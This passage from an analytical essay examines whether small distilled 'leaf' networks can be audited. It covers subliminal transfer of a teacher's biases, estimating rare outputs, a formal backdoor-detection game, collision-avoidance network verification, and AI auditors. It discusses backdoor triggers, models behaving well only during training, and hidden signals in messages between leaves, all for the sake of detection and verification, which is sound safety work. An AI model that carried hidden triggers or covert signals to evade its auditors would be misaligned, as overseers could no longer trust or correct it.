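| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

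Chance cannot account for these counts. Between different architectures, for example, 774 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 229. Transfer without a shared start is therefore real but usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability.

The accidental explanation also seems incomplete. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, so different models may carry the signal in different ways.

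When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, the preference passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less surprising, because the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear" can directly reflect its preference. In one test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost none of the preference passed on after the researchers excluded the animals' names from the comparison.

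### Which leaves are at risk

A maintenance leaf with its own design and random starting parameters does not meet the theorem's condition, and it lacks the matching output layers that Brockers and colleagues relied on. Because it can only answer "fault" or "routine", it cannot produce a statement about loving owls, and any unwanted trait would have to consist of wrong answers for certain sentences.

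Suppose the teacher favours one manufacturer and marks reports about that company's pumps as routine. If the training data includes those reports, the leaf can learn the bias directly from their labels. To prevent this, the builder might remove every report that mentions the manufacturer. If the leaf has separate parameters for each word, the ones for the manufacturer's name then stay at their random starting values, which are unrelated to the teacher's bias. The bias could still pass through remaining clues, such as a part number that only this manufacturer uses, but people could in principle find them.

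In a leaf made by fine-tuning an existing language model, by contrast, the parameters for the manufacturer's name are already connected to the rest of the network, much as they are in a teacher built from the same base model. In this situation, which is the one the theorem describes, training on other sentences can move the leaf's shared layers toward the teacher's and so change how the leaf treats the name, even though the name never appears in the data.

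Training on ordinary work documents may weaken the transfer without stopping it. Li, Ying and colleagues had a teacher model that favored cats respond to different kinds of prompts. Its student chose the cat 90.8% of the time after training on responses about random numbers and 34.3% after training on responses to medical questions, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. A leaf model that learns only one label per sentence would receive much less of its teacher's output than these students did, but none of these experiments tested one.

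Pruning the teacher itself carries a more direct risk, because the leaf keeps some of the teacher's parameters and a trait can survive in them without passing through any data. If the builder instead prunes the base model and then trains it on the teacher's outputs, the theorem does not strictly apply, because pruning changes the leaf's outputs before training begins. But the leaf may still have the teacher's original output layers, which were enough for transfer between the digit classifiers. Nobody appears to have tested pruned students for subliminal learning.

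A builder who has to start from an existing model can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model. This requires knowing where both models came from, which companies do not always publish. Cloud and colleagues, for example, could only infer that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share an origin.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites evidence that ordinary text carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do. A new leaf that learns language from teacher-written text could therefore pick up more of the teacher's traits than a leaf that learns only labels. Using human-written text for the general training would avoid this.

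### Room for a trait in a few hundred parameters

Even a very small network could have room for a simple rule in addition to its task. By the rough estimate of two to four bits per parameter, 432 parameters could store at least 864 bits, and picking out one word from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits.

A trait may not need spare parameters either. In ARC's network for ten bids, the numbers in memory are never negative, so slightly raising the 16 parameters in the fourth row of C would favour the fourth bidder. The network would stay the same size but give more wrong answers. Training on correct labels would counteract this, but training on a biased teacher's labels might not.

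Experiments provide little evidence about networks this small. Brockers and colleagues narrowed the student's first hidden layer while keeping its output layers the same as the teacher's original ones, and the narrowest students learned to read digits poorly. Even a student with eight neurons in that layer has about 13,700 parameters, more than 30 times as many as ARC's network. Reading digits is also much harder than following a rule about one word, so a student too small to read digits might easily learn such a rule. The 433-parameter network in the particle-physics study gained nothing from any teacher, but that study measured skill at the task, not unrelated traits.

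zroe1, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes a still smaller case, a teacher made of two tables with four parameters each. The student copies the teacher's second table and adjusts only its first, so that it matches one of the teacher's two outputs. It may then partly match the other output as well. zroe1 calls these ideas speculative, and the model has no ReLU. However, the two-parameter example above also shows transfer, so small size alone cannot rule it out.

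The evidence that tiny leaves don't inherit a teacher's traits therefore rests mainly on their starting from different parameters than the teacher, and it comes from larger networks. A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could plant a simple bias in a teacher, remove every training example that shows it, and train a few thousand students of about 400 parameters, half from the teacher's starting parameters and half from new random ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

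## What audited leaves would guarantee

A complete audit would reveal any unwanted behaviour a leaf learned in training, but nobody can yet fully audit a leaf with more than a few dozen parameters. Auditors must use weaker methods to look for rare behaviour in larger leaves, and the builder must work out what a system of partly understood leaves guarantees as a whole.

### Rare behaviour in one leaf

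Suppose a maintenance leaf marks every report about one obscure valve as routine, and such reports make up one in ten million sentences. A test on 100,000 random sentences has a 99% chance of including none of them. This behavior could still do harm, since the plant might install forty of these valves next year. Heavy use can also make very unlikely outputs almost certain to occur at least once, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

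In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate such small probabilities. For transformers with one, two and four layers, they chose output tokens that a model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs for each of eight kinds of random text. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce one of these outputs.

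The most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change:

probability = average of (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in normal use, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If reports about the valve make up a tenth of the test sentences, they are a million times more common than in normal use, so each wrong answer on them is weighted by one millionth. Wu and Hilton choose q using gradients, which measure how strongly each input token pushes the model toward the output in question.

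Another method extrapolates from the activations in the model's last hidden layer. It splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 2¹⁶ samples become 2³². The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Importance sampling is fundamentally limited because it must find actual inputs that cause the behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs suggest that the year is 2032. A tester would have to write convincing news from the future. Someone who looked inside the model might instead find a few neurons that together trigger the bad behaviour, and could estimate its probability without knowing what text would activate each neuron.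 Methods that use the model's internals this way do not yet work well, and Hilton says that methods that ignore most of the internals are currently ahead.

All of these methods also need a formal description of the behaviour being checked. For example, an auditor can ask how often the leaf answers "routine" when a sentence names the valve, but only after someone suspects that mentioning the valve affects the answer.

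### Catching a planted trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied behaviour that nobody has described in advance. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and a function f that answers yes or no to each input. The function must belong to a class F, such as all networks of a certain design.
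2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to tell which.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the whole function, including its parameters. The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it, or choose f after seeing it, could make the two cases indistinguishable, and the defender could only guess.

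Christiano and colleagues' first theorem gives the best possible confidence when computing time is unlimited:

confidence = max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor. A defender can therefore catch backdoors much rarer than 1/VC(F).

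The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' predictions for the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function's prediction reflects f. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the predictions disagree in most of the trials.

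This result favours small leaves. A leaf with two possible answers and 432 parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^13,824 different versions, since 432 × 32 = 13,824. Giving every combination of answers to d inputs takes 2^d functions, so the leaf's VC dimension is at most 13,824. The constant in the proof is about 15. For a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the defender therefore errs in at most about

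15 × 13,824 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.02%

of cases. The same calculation for Needle, the tool-calling model with 26 million parameters, gives more than 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

However, the defence behind this theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a real leaf. Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that the defender's running time grows polynomially with the length of the input and with 1/δ, provided the backdoor is rare enough. They prove that a class is efficiently defendable if an efficient program can learn any of its functions from random examples, to any desired accuracy. Some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently in this way, at least when programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are provably hard to detect,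 even for a defender who can read the entire program.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree tests single bits of the input, one at a time, until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the inputs are uniformly random, it makes 15 or more tests on at most 1,000/2¹⁵, or about 3%, of inputs. A change that affects only one input in a billion, about 2⁻³⁰, has to depend on at least 30 bits, so the original and altered trees must together make at least 30 tests on an input it affects. The original probably makes fewer than 15 of them, which leaves at least 16 for the altered tree. The defender can raise an alarm whenever a tree makes 15 or more tests, and this check takes no longer than running the tree.

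The check succeeds because a very rare exception needs a long list of conditions, which is visible in a decision tree. Christiano and colleagues prove nothing comparable for neural networks and say such defences are scarce. This is another reason to turn a leaf into readable rules where possible.

None of these theorems properly covers inherited behaviour, because no attacker has to make that behaviour work for a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about models that learn on their own to behave well only during training. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying there, since a similar learning process produced the problem. Relearning might also reproduce a bias that a leaf inherited from its teacher, especially if the new models share the leaf's starting parameters, as in subliminal learning. The game also requires the defender only to raise an alarm on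 one input while the leaf is running, so winning it does not certify the leaf before it runs.

Premise 4 therefore holds for leaves that people can audit completely. For larger leaves, it depends mostly on how carefully the builder controls the training.

### Ten right answers in a row

A system usually needs several leaves to be right. If each call to a leaf is right with probability a and the errors are independent, ten calls are all right with probability a¹⁰. The table shows this probability for the accuracies of ARC's three networks, along with the two extremes for errors that are not independent.

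| Accuracy of one call | All ten right, independent errors | All ten right, errors never coincide | All ten right, errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.3% (432 parameters) | 62% | 53% | 95.3% |
| 98.5% (32 parameters) | 86% | 85% | 98.5% |
| One error in 13,000 (10 parameters) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With a hundred independent calls, the chances that every call is correct fall to 0.8%, 22% and 99.2%. For all hundred to be correct 99% of the time, each leaf can make only about one error in 10,000 calls.

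Correlated errors usually help a chain like this, because mistakes that occur together spoil fewer jobs, but they harm systems that use several leaves to check one another. If three leaves with 95.3% accuracy vote on the same question, the majority is wrong only 0.6% of the time when their errors are independent. When they all make the same errors, it is wrong 4.7% of the time, the same as a single leaf. Leaves distilled from one teacher are likely to be closer to making the same errors, as the shared false alarms in the particle-physics study suggest. Their failures may also cluster in time, for example in the week when a plant starts using a new machine.

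The job can still succeed after a leaf gives a wrong answer, because code can reject the answer if it is impossible, or later steps may not depend on it. But a wrong answer can also give the next leaf an input unlike any in its audit, and the accuracy measured in that audit then no longer applies.

### Guarantees that depend on other parts

Engineers handle such dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes a guarantee as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is an assumption about the rest of the system, M is a component and P is a property. The triple means that P holds whenever M runs in a system that satisfies A. A simple rule then joins two components:

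- If ⟨A, leaf, P⟩ holds
- and the code that feeds the leaf always satisfies A,
- then P holds for the two together.

ARC's ten-parameter network shows how this could work for an auction with two bidders. Let A be "both bids are positive and differ by at least 1%", and let P be "the answer is the position of the lower bid". Apart from possible rounding errors, the triple holds because the network gives wrong answers only when the bids are much closer together than that. A few lines of code can reject bids that violate A. The auction house then has a guarantee for every auction it accepts, which is much stronger than an average accuracy.

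Average accuracies are harder to combine. If a change elsewhere in the system makes some inputs up to c times as common as they were in the audit, the leaf's error rate can grow by a factor of up to c. With c = 20, an error rate of one in 13,000 rises to at most 0.15%, which may be acceptable, but an error rate of 4.7% could rise to 94%.

The maintenance leaf's assumption would be something like "the input is a complete sentence by a technician at this plant", which code cannot fully check. If another leaf splits reports into sentences and cuts "Checked for leaks, none found" after the comma, the maintenance leaf receives "Checked for leaks" and could make a mistake that no test on complete sentences would have revealed. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls finding suitable assumptions and guarantees the main challenge of the approach.

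A builder can also start from the property the whole system should have and work out what each network must do. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) divides a safety proof this way. A specialized solver proves that the network meets its specification, and a general proof assistant shows that the specification makes the physical system safe. The paper reports only one known earlier attempt to verify such a system with this method.

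### Forty-five small networks for avoiding collisions

The best-studied system of small networks is a prototype of ACAS Xu, which issues turning advice to help an unmanned aircraft avoid another aircraft. Its developers first computed the advice for a grid of situations and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, too large for the certified computers on many aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how networks can replace the table and use a thousandth of the space.

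The prototype switches between 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network receives the distance, two angles and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons, a network has 13,305 parameters, about 31 times as many as ARC's network for ten bids. Nobody has explained these networks completely, but their inputs have clear physical meanings, so people can state properties for a verifier to check.

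Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the first such properties. Each ReLU has two possible states, so a network with 300 of them could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ separate cases. Their tool starts with tentative values for all the neurons, even if some violate the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It divides the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same neuron keep failing. These were some of the results:

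| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "do nothing" scores well enough | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "do nothing" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "do nothing" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in both versions |
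| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| After "weak left" and with a large vertical separation, the advice is "do nothing" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, and fixing it would require retraining. Some proofs were slow. The 41 in the first row took about 110 hours in total.

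A proof about one network's answer does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the system gives new advice every second and that advice affects the situation the networks receive next. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called the earlier properties "only sanity checks". They built two simpler systems, one for climbing and descending and one for turning, and calculated every situation that could arise from each piece of advice within set limits on the aircraft's motion. Both systems were safe within those limits, but looser limits allowed potential collisions. The turning system also assumed one fixed speed for each aircraft.

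*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that the 45-network prototype had still not been proven to avoid every collision. Bak and Tran (2022) then showed, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, that no such proof was possible. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the system's advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as passing within 500 feet at the same altitude. Their method rounds positions, speeds and directions to a grid, then works backwards from every possible collision to check whether the system could have led to it. It usually found such a case in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding produced real collisions.

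In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back in. In another, the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the measured angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Other failures involved a slow aircraft that began to turn too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer warning range might prevent these, so the fault may lie partly in the system's design, which even a perfect audit of each network would not have fixed.

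Random testing would have missed many of these encounters. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes converged during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million simulations. None of the 150 million simulations of converging aircraft produced a collision in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, but Bak and Tran's method found one at 964 feet per second.

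Using the same method, Bak and Tran also proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on all the relevant ones without analysing its parameters. A builder could do this for any leaf that receives only a few numbers.

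Another remedy is to keep part of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system that first looks up the current situation in a small stored table and runs the network only if it finds no entry. A leaf's builder could similarly use readable code to handle cases where the network is known to fail.

### How large a system the tools can check

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The networks had from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. Many problems concern only tiny changes to one image, and even these can be difficult. In a separate test on 60,000 such problems, the best tool failed to finish 5% within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest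 network, it failed to finish 14%.

Benchmarks that require a property to hold in every situation mostly use smaller networks. One set covers all possible states of simple control systems, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Benchmarks for the complete loop of controller and machine also use small networks, and those in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include controllers with 50, 100 and 220 neurons.

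A set of small networks can also be harder to check than one large network. Ladner and colleagues describe a database component in which one network's prediction decides which of several others runs next. The tools could not easily handle this switch, so the researchers who proposed the problem trained a single larger network to replace the set. This is a problem for the argument for small leaves, which depends on many networks connected by such choices. Until recently, the competition's language for writing properties could not describe several networks at once.

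Language adds another difficulty because a separate step may have to turn words into numbers before a small model can process them. One competition problem, for example, uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. It seems similar to a maintenance leaf, but its input is 30 numbers per sentence instead of words. If a large language model produces those numbers, a proof about the classifier doesn't cover most of the processing.

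### The dividing step and the messages

If a large model divides each job into steps, the system remains partly opaque even when people understand every leaf, because nobody can say why the model chose a particular plan. Suppose the plan for a safety review includes questions about pumps and belts but none about valves. Every leaf may answer its question correctly, and the review will still miss a broken valve. A fixed plan in ordinary code avoids this problem because people can review it once. This works for routine jobs but gives up much of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

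Messages between leaves can also carry more information than people notice. A leaf that answers "fault" or "routine" passes on at most one bit. A choice among ten labels can carry about 3.3 bits, and 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry almost 500. If a leaf writes free text, a later leaf may respond to details of its wording that mean nothing to a human reader. Training the leaves together, which Ought warns against, would encourage this.

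Even when leaves pass only short messages, their combined effect can be harmful. Suppose one leaf labels reports about a certain manufacturer "unclear" more often than others, and the next leaf gives unclear reports a low priority. Each tendency might seem harmless to the person auditing that leaf, but together they delay repairs to that manufacturer's machines. To find this, an auditor has to examine the leaves as a group and check which differences in the input can affect the final decision. Small sets of labels make that feasible, because code can list every combination of messages.

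### The work of a hundred audits

The labour for an audit depends mainly on the number of parameters. Suppose an auditor can explain nine parameters a day, the pace for OpenAI's string circuit, and works 220 days a year. For 100 different leaves, each audited once by one person, the labour would be:

| Parameters per leaf | Days per leaf | Years of work for 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
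| 432 | 48 | 22 |
| 13,305 (one ACAS Xu network) | 1,478 | 670 |
| 26.3 million (Needle) | 2.9 million | 1.3 million |

These figures are very rough. Ordinary networks probably take longer to audit than OpenAI's weight-sparse one, as ARC's unfinished work on the 432-parameter network suggests. But auditors would get faster with practice, and a leaf used in many places needs only one audit. If the owner retrains every leaf twice a year and wants two people to check each version, the labour quadruples. A hundred leaves of 432 parameters would then need about 87 full-time auditors.

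The audits can also be wrong. If each audit has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 audits does.

AI systems could do the audits. They already write capable verification software. In two months, a two-person team used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. Writing a verifier is a different task from explaining a network, but this is good evidence that AI can take over much of the technical work.

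An AI auditor is itself a large opaque model, so its report alone would not make a leaf checkable. It could also share a bias with the leaf's teacher, especially if both come from the same base model. The auditor should therefore have to supply evidence that a simpler program can check. If it reports a fault, anyone can easily confirm this by running the leaf on the input in question. A claim that no fault exists needs a proof, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For a complete audit, the AI could write a readable program and prove that it gives the same answers as the leaf. An ordinary proof checker could then verify the proof, regardless of how the AI found it.

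People would still have to read the 100 programs and decide whether each does what it should. At an hour each, that would take one person two and a half weeks. But an hour is enough only if the program is short, and there may be no short program for a leaf that processes free text.
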